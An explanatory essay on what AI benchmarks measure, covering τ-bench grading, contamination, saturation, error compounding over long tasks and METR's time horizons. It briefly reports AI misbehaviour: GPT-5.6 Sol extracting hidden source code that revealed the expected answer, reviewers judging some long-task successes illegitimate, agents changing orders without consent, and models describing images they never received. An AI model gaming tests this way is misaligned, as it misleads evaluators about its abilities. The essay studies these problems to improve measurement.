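# What AI Evaluations Should Measure: Accuracy on Single Tasks, Recovery from Errors, and Adaptation

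## What a benchmark score is, and the abilities in dispute

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and decide which changes to keep, and companies and governments cite the scores as evidence of what AI can do. In most benchmarks, the system receives many separate tasks and starts each with no record of the others. Its score is the share of tasks it solves, called its single-task accuracy.

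Critics argue that accuracy leaves out abilities that determine whether a system is useful or dangerous, such as correcting its own mistakes or improving at a job over time. The argument matters more in practice now that AI systems book travel, edit code and move money instead of only answering questions. Researchers have built tests for several of these abilities, and the dispute is over what those tests add.

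### One task, from request to percentage

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer service. In its airline half, the system under test works as a booking agent with a simulated database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It also has a written airline policy and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the system cannot see.

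In one script, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20. Li wants the cheapest economy flight leaving at 11 a.m. or later, has three bags, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. The script instructs the simulated customer to volunteer nothing, so the agent has to ask for these details.

In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the agent looks up Li's profile and finds two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The customer turns both down and mentions the 11 a.m. limit for the first time. The agent then searches for one-stop trips and finds four. The cheapest costs $204 but leaves at 7 a.m.; the two that leave late enough cost $255 and $261. The customer takes the $255 trip. Airline policy allows one certificate per booking, so the agent charges $250 to the larger certificate and $5 to a credit card, then calls the tool that writes the reservation.

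The grading software compares the final database with the one that the answer key would produce. Here the key contains one new reservation, with those two flights, three free bags and that split of the payment. If the customer asked for a figure, such as a refund amount, the software also checks that the agent's messages contain it. A run that passes every check scores 1, and any other run scores 0. An agent that booked the right flights but charged the wrong card would score 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Agents get no credit for being polite or for falsely reporting success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

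The airline part has 50 tasks, so each counts for two percentage points of the score. Yao and colleagues ran every task at least three times and averaged the results. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models they tried in June 2024, scored 35.2%. That figure is now only of historical interest.

The percentage is only as accurate as the answer keys used to compute it. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could change an order without the customer's consent, break the policy and still score 1. Conversely, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight task in a later version of the benchmark because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Some keys were also wrong. The cleaned airline set on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops the rest for faults such as wrong passenger details or answers that contradict the policy.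 *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026 by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, includes further corrections.

### Model, agent and harness

GPT-4o is a model, meaning the trained network without the software around it. A model only turns input into output, so it cannot book anything on its own. Other software, called the harness, has to show it the policy and the customer's messages, carry out the tool calls it writes, return the results, and end the run (after 30 actions, in τ-bench). The harness determines what the model sees, keeps and can do. An agent is a model that acts in steps through tools and sees the results, so a test of an agent always tests what Anthropic calls "the harness and the model working together".

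The harness can greatly affect a score. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the text the models saw, GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell by 22.4 percentage points, and the weaker GPT-3.5's fell by 1.2. The networks and the tasks had not changed. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and comparing two models' scores means little if their harnesses differ.

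The harness also determines what carries over from one task to the next. If it clears everything after each booking, the agent cannot improve with practice, even if the model could have used the experience well.

### From a score to an ability

Mia Li's reservation is evidence from one run. The claim that the agent can handle an airline's customers is an inference from many such runs, and inferences of this kind have been wrong before. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, retells the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer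 or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping, rather than doing arithmetic.

Psychologists use the word construct for a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

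Physical fitness is an everyday example, which the AI researcher François Chollet also uses as an analogy for intelligence. Fitness can't be measured directly, so a tester times a run or counts sit-ups and infers fitness from the result. A sit-up count has some validity for most people, because fit people tend to manage more. It has much less for someone who has practiced only sit-ups for a month, because their count has risen but they may run and swim no better than before.

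Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into parts where such a gap can arise. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The developers then make a claim about the phenomenon based on the metric. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. They counted even modest evidence, such as a statement that the tasks came from real work, so the share with strong evidence is presumably lower.

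### Having a skill and acquiring new ones

The example of the person who trained only for sit-ups roughly illustrates an argument that Chollet (2019) made about AI in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defines skill as competence at a particular task, and intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A test of skill at a known task cannot measure this efficiency, because developers can produce the skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying as much training data as it needs.

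Chess is Chollet's main illustration. In the 1970s many researchers thought that strong chess required the whole range of human reasoning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor its method carried over to anything beyond similar board games. Chess skill is much better evidence of general ability in a human, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have learned it, and could have learned other things in the same way, whereas software can make the same moves without such learning.

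Chollet, who went on to formalize the idea mathematically and build a set of puzzles around it, accepts tests of skill as the right measure when the specified task is all anyone wants from the system. A buyer who only wants a chess program can judge it on chess. That condition is harder to meet in ordinary work, where airlines redesign their websites and employers change their travel rules. Speed of learning matters there too, but so does initial skill, because an agent that starts out incompetent will cause its users trouble at first even if it learns quickly.

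### The abilities in dispute

Suppose a company has an agent book staff travel. In the first week, an employee asks for a flight to Portland, meaning Oregon, and the agent books one to Portland, Maine. Similar requests arrive over the following weeks. Four abilities come up repeatedly in the debate, and each concerns a different part of this story.

**Recovery** means correcting a mistake and completing the original task. Correction means undoing the effect of one particular error, as when the agent finds the wrong city on the ticket, cancels it and gets a refund. To recover, the agent must also get the employee a seat to Oregon, with the company paying for only one ticket.

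Some errors start outside the agent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a subscription renewal in which the payment service takes the money but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice. The office equivalent is two tickets for one passenger. UndoBench deliberately creates such failures, called injected faults, and its main results count a run as a recovery only if the agent reaches the goal with no duplicated or missing effects. Recovering from the Portland mistake takes a somewhat different ability, because nothing in the environment has broken, no error message appears, and the agent has to discover that its own decision was wrong.

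**Repetition** has two meanings that need separate names. One is consistency, which is whether the agent does the same thing again when given the same request in the same circumstances. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The office could give trips with several stops to a person if the agent always mishandled them, but it would not know which bookings to reassign if the agent ruined a quarter of them at random.

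Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. The office needs pass^k because it can't try several flights for the same trip and keep the best one. An agent can also be consistently wrong. One that books Maine every time gets a perfect score on the measure of consistent outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues use.

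The other meaning of repetition is practice, or improvement with experience. The office agent improves with practice if making a mistake in week one makes it less likely to repeat that mistake in week five. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this improvement with sequences of related problems. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with obscure column names and prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that works out these conventions early and remembers them can answer later questions with fewer exploratory queries.

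Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps what it learned from earlier questions, and in the stateless run it starts each question without that information. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. They subtract the stateless score because a strong system that learns nothing can still outscore a weak one that learns a good deal.

To measure consistency, a tester has to wipe the agent's memory between attempts so that every attempt starts from the same state, but measuring improvement with practice requires preserving that memory. If memory survives by accident in a test of consistency, an agent that learns will look erratic.

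**Transfer** is the effect that experience with one task has on performance at another. After the Portland mistake, the agent might also start checking ambiguous place names when it reserves hotels and trains. Transfer can also do harm. An agent that has concluded that "Portland" means Oregon will also send the employee in Boston there, even if that employee wanted Maine. There is no sharp line between practice on similar bookings and transfer to a new task, so testers decide where to draw it when they choose the tasks.

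**Learning from examples** does not require the agent to make a mistake. A travel manager might show the agent four bookings that the company approved and two that it refused, without stating the rule. The agent has to infer, for example, that business class is acceptable only on flights longer than six hours, and then apply this to a new request. When the examples are part of the model's input and its weights stay the same, researchers call this in-context learning. It differs from practice because the agent is given the evidence instead of gathering it through its own attempts. Of the four abilities, this is closest to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill from little experience.

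### Two questions about these abilities

Rabanser and colleagues describe consistency and the other aspects of reliability that they study as "independent of raw capability". A system can be highly capable but unreliable, or weaker but dependable within its limits. Although capability and reliability can diverge, the most accurate agents in use might also be the most consistent and the quickest to learn, in which case separate tests would add expense but little information.

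According to measurement theory, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If scores on one predict scores on the other no better than a geography quiz does, there is little reason to think that either measures mathematics in particular. Similarly, if a recovery score ranks models in the same order as accuracy does, it gives little reason to believe that recovery is a separate ability.

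Even when one of these abilities is clearly distinct, it is an open question whether anyone can measure it well. If an agent repeats a payment request, whether the customer is charged twice depends partly on whether the payment server recognizes the repeat, so a recovery score can reflect the server as well as the agent. A test of whether a model improves with practice fails if the model already knew the answers from its training, so Asawa and colleagues built their tasks around conventions that a model could not know in advance. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words the same request differently from run to run, which may cause some of the agent's apparent inconsistency.

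## What accuracy on single tasks shows and leaves out

### The case for accuracy

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, illustrates why accuracy became the standard measure. Each task comes from a real problem report about an open-source program. The agent receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The grading software then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the change has not broken anything else.

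Once such tests exist, grading takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. Developers can compare their systems on one scale, provided they use matching harnesses. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) was written to retire a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, but it acknowledges that scores on that version gave a strong signal of progress for some time after its release in 2024.

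Defenders can also argue that hard tasks already test much of what critics say is missing. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, consists of 113 long programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent works alone in a sealed environment without internet access, and a hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves. Few agents are likely to get such long tasks right on the first try. Most will probably have to run the code, read the error messages and try again, so an agent that could not plan or correct itself should score badly.

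Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) defends smaller problems as a way to find out why agents fail at large practical tasks, since one possible cause is that the agent cannot reason through a problem that comes up during the task.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) offer a more theoretical defense in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that intelligence is too vague a target because psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers don't agree on what it is. They also find that supposed tests of intelligence predict little. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI, the puzzles that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper, did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

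Dhar and colleagues would instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks. If Q gives the probability of each task t, and f(t) is the model's score on it from 0 to 1, generality is the average of f(t) weighted by Q. This definition requires no theory about what produces the scores. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks also reduces the estimate's error by a factor of about √n, so an estimate from 100 tasks is roughly ten times as precise as an estimate from one.

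This is a good argument against judging intelligence by a single puzzle score, but a weaker defense of existing benchmarks. The √n result assumes that testers draw tasks at random from the work they care about, whereas most benchmark builders collect tasks they can find and grade. Votes on LMArena also reflect taste, so a mismatch between those votes and ARC-AGI scores does not show which is the worse measure.

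### Test items in the training data

Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists several reasons a score may overstate what a system can do. One is contamination, where the training data included the benchmark's questions, often with their answers. Another is what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, where a model that has not seen the exact question pieces together an answer from similar ones.

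*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of contamination from November 2026. It covers four Chinese base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes continued with the benchmark's next questions and their answers, in order, and in one case reproduced the typo "examble".

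The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer when neither was in its input. By this standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of the word problems in GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's recalculated average probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked problems without having memorized them.

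Contamination can be harder to see in finished products. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later release of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

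Testers can also check for memorization by changing the tasks slightly. The MaxxBench benchmark alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a replication in which Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones, with the same harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Datacurve had written the original tasks from scratch to limit contamination, so these drops suggest that newly written tasks do not stay a fair test for long. However, some altered tasks may be harder, and both models kept more than four-fifths of their original scores.

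### Right answers without the ability

A system can also answer questions it has never seen without using the ability the test is supposed to measure, as Clever Hans did. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding and put the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models without mentioning that anything was missing. The models often described pictures they had never received, and on average they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

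Some correct answers are luck, since even a random guesser gets part of a multiple-choice test right. Others can come from patterns in the test itself. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, which cannot process images, on the public practice questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to exploit patterns in the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark. Luck is a poor explanation for this result, and memorized answers are unlikely because the underlying model came out a year before the benchmark.

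Benchmark builders often screen for questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling the model that it has no image and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse with that instruction than when nobody told it the image was missing, so the usual screening misses some of these questions.

### Averages that hide the conditions of failure

A self-driving car can fail predictably or at random. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical cars that complete the same share of trips safely. One struggles only on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other occasionally crashes for no apparent reason.

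An average also depends on the mix of tasks. In another example from Burnell and colleagues, an agent reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent and it passes them all, its success rate rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. Burnell and colleagues suggest labeling each task with features that should affect its difficulty, such as fog or distance, and reporting the success rate for each combination of features.

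Dhar and colleagues support breadth but agree that an average score is not enough. They would plot success against difficulty, because two systems with the same average may differ in where they fail, one on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. Such a plot needs a trustworthy scale of difficulty, which is hard to construct for AI because models fail at some things that people find easy.

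### Errors of different sizes

Most accuracy scores treat all failures alike. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) object that a coding agent that deletes a company's database does far more damage than one that misspells a command. To measure the size of errors, they used a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each team had written one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, working from a description without seeing the data. The organizers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the correct answers.

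Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times. Three of its scripts failed to run. Eight had average errors similar to those of the middle-ranked human entries. Five were catastrophically wrong, and the worst two were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, where statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. If passing meant matching the middle-ranked human entries, the model would score 40%, and a mediocre script would get the same zero as one that was off by billions of standard deviations.

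The experiment covers only one task and one model, which newer models have overtaken. It also compares 20 unselected attempts with scripts that human teams had chosen to submit. Anyone who checked the results would also notice an error of 100 billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues doubt that people will reliably check, and cite a law firm that filed court documents containing invented cases.

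Wang (2026) argues in *ERRORQUAKE* that severe errors make up a larger share of some systems' failures than of others', so ranking systems by accuracy may not rank them correctly by safety. Among 21 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each got 58.6% of factual questions wrong, but by Wang's index DeepSeek's mistakes were more concentrated at the severe end. The evidence is shaky because the models' ranking on the index changed considerably when Wang used a coarser severity scale, and the index hardly agreed with a simpler measure of how many errors were severe.

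Considering the severity of a system's failures can also make it appear less dangerous. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. They most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic.

### Saturation and the old recipe

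A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, so it approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 400 questions. If the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is about 0.86, which the paper classes as high saturation. If the fifth-best scores 75%, the index is about 0.03.

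By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were saturated. But that count depends on a debatable choice. They treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large benchmarks from distorting the results. With the usual formula, the three-point gap in the example would give an index of about 0.05 instead of 0.86. Switching formulas leaves the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation category.

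Saturation of a valid test may mean that the leading models have solved the task, but scores can also level off because the remaining tasks are faulty. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then had engineers examine 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A system that solved every task except the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, close to what the leading models had already reached.

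OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a system that scores 80% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It may have passed them because some tests were too lenient, or because it guessed or remembered requirements missing from the instructions.

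In a May 2026 essay, Epoch AI concludes that the classic recipe for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. The recipe calls for text-only tasks that take an expert no more than several hours, are easy to grade, and are still done better by human experts than by AI. Epoch's main example of a benchmark that followed the recipe and no longer works is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that took a long time to saturate. Epoch proposes giving up at least one of the recipe's four elements.

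Images are the easiest addition to benchmarks. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part, and the top models got around 40% right. Benchmark builders could also set longer tasks, such as large software projects or a series of games in which a player can improve. They could accept work that is hard to grade and have it judged the way professionals judge one another's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions. Or they could set problems no human has solved, as long as a computer can check the answers.

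Epoch acknowledges that such benchmarks take more time and money. Some also lose part of accuracy's appeal, because a panel of judges is expensive and hard for another laboratory to reproduce.

### What better accuracy tests could repair

Mitchell's essay ends with a different emphasis, arguing that "rather than harder benchmarks, we need more rigorous evaluation methods". Harder questions do not help if models can still find shortcuts, but many of the methods Mitchell recommends, such as control experiments, could be part of an ordinary accuracy test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual puzzles on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine. In a control run with the images removed, GPT-5.5 solved two. The control run used the model's lowest reasoning setting and the main run used a high one, so the results are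 not strictly comparable, but the puzzles' wording seems to give away few answers.

New or secret questions reduce contamination for a while, and reporting results by condition shows differences that an average hides. Testers can also weight errors by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) rates medical advice by the harm it could cause, including harm from leaving something out, and compares it with doing nothing. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarizes the results, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A test that checked only whether each recommendation was correct would miss most of these severe errors. But weighting requires someone to judge how bad each error is, and experts may disagree.

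Harder tasks can make the differences between leading systems visible again. On *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of 20 model configurations available in September 2026, at 38.3%. But builders often make a test hard by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a companion benchmark on professional documents, includes only items that at least two leading models had failed, and warns that its pass rates therefore do not describe professional document work in general.

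*GDP.pdf* also distinguishes between a "ceiling question", how hard a task a model can manage, and a "floor question", what it can be counted on to get right every time. Answering the floor question requires repeated attempts at each task, however good the tasks are. Some benchmarks already run each task several times, with five attempts in *GDP.xlsx* and four in DeepSWE, but their headline scores average the attempts.

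When each task starts from a clean state, no choice of questions or weights can measure whether a system improves with practice or applies what it learned on one task to another. Learning from a few examples is easier to test, because a single task can contain both the examples and the new case.

Long tasks give an agent chances to make mistakes and recover from them, as defenders of accuracy point out, but the final score does not show whether it did. An agent that writes a correct fix on its first try gets the same pass as one that breaks the program and then repairs it. If an agent fails, the score does not show whether it noticed its mistake. More accurate agents also make fewer errors, so these tests reveal less about how they would handle one.

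## How errors add up over a long task, and what recovery changes

Suppose an agent works through a task of n steps. It gets each step wrong with probability e and corrects each error with probability r, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. To do lasting damage a step has to go wrong and stay wrong, which happens with probability e(1 − r). If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is therefore

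(1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table gives results for an agent that makes one error per 100 steps on average (e = 0.01). The last column is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Share of errors corrected (r) | Success at 100 steps | Success at 500 steps | Length for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.18 | 44% | 1.6% | 84 steps |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 138 steps |
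| 0.9 | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

If two agents make errors at the same rate over a 500-step task, the one that corrects none of them almost always fails, while the one that corrects nine in ten succeeds more often than not.

An agent must notice an error to correct it, so r is the share of errors the agent notices multiplied by the share of those it repairs. An agent that notices 20% of its errors and repairs 90% of those has an r of only 0.18, and completes 44% of 100-step tasks. Repairing every error it notices would raise that to only 45%, whereas noticing 40% of its errors, with the same 90% repair rate, would raise it to 53%.

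### Where the formula is too simple

The formula leaves out the steps that repairs take. If each repair takes 20 extra steps, which can go wrong like any others, success at 500 steps with r = 0.9 drops from 61% to about 54%. It drops further if the agent notices an error late and has to redo more work, or if the harness ends the run after a fixed number of actions.

Some errors also can't be undone, such as emailing private data to the wrong customer. If one error in five is permanent, r cannot exceed 0.8. An agent that corrects all the rest would complete 82% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 500-step tasks. But many slips in real work do no harm even if nobody corrects them, so e should count only errors that affect the result.

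The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. A travel agent that takes Portland to mean the city in Maine may book the flight, the hotel and the rental car there, making three errors from one cause. If errors always came in groups of five, at the same average of one per 100 steps, about 82% of 100-step tasks would contain no errors, compared with 37% when errors are independent. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to success on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

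### Whether one error leads to more

Errors would also cluster if one mistake caused a model to make others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers measure accuracy on each turn by comparing the new total with the model's own previous total, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

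When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the input or the earlier errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely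 way, which makes another wrong sum likely after a page of them.

Self-conditioning makes an error more harmful than the formula assumes, and correcting it may not be enough if the wrong answer stays in the model's input. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced the effect. Prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the original finding may not describe current systems. However, a model can ignore its earlier mistakes and still do this addition well, because each turn requires only the last total and a new number. An agent that edits a large program has to build on its earlier edits, including the bad ones. Sinha and colleagues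 also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including a simulated online shop.

Reasoning models can do worse on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on chains of simple calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when it had to do 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

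The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of Qwen3-8B's loss and about half of the other model's, so this problem is largely separate from self-conditioning. Both models are small and open-weight, and the effect may be much smaller in leading systems. But the effect still violates the formula's assumption in another way, because the error rate e depends on the number of steps n.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 9,800 steps and Claude one per 1,900. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single additions, so the fivefold difference between them would be hard to detect. The totals do not show whether GPT-5 made fewer errors or corrected more of them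 while reasoning.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long the work takes people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

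The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the chance of success at a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. In a post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) also derives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

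In 2026, the best models' time horizons became too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

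The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about those times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

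Cheating adds further uncertainty. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If reviewers miss an illegitimate success, an agent that got stuck and then cheated looks like one that recovered.

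### A half-life for agents

Under the formula for independent steps, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that an exponential curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would take. The 50% horizon therefore works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

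Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. These all fall below Ord's prediction, which looks more like a systematic departure than noise.

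Ord inferred from the fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference does not follow from the shape of the curve, because any constant rate of correction produces an exponential curve. In the table above, an agent that corrects 90% of its errors has a half-life ten times as long as that of an agent that corrects none, but both curves are exponential.

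People's success rates, by contrast, fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the pattern might simply come from combining data on people of different ability.

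In 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for AI agents too. Zhao quotes Ord's new conclusion that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The hazard rate is the risk that an agent that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even if agents do not get better at catching errors as they work.

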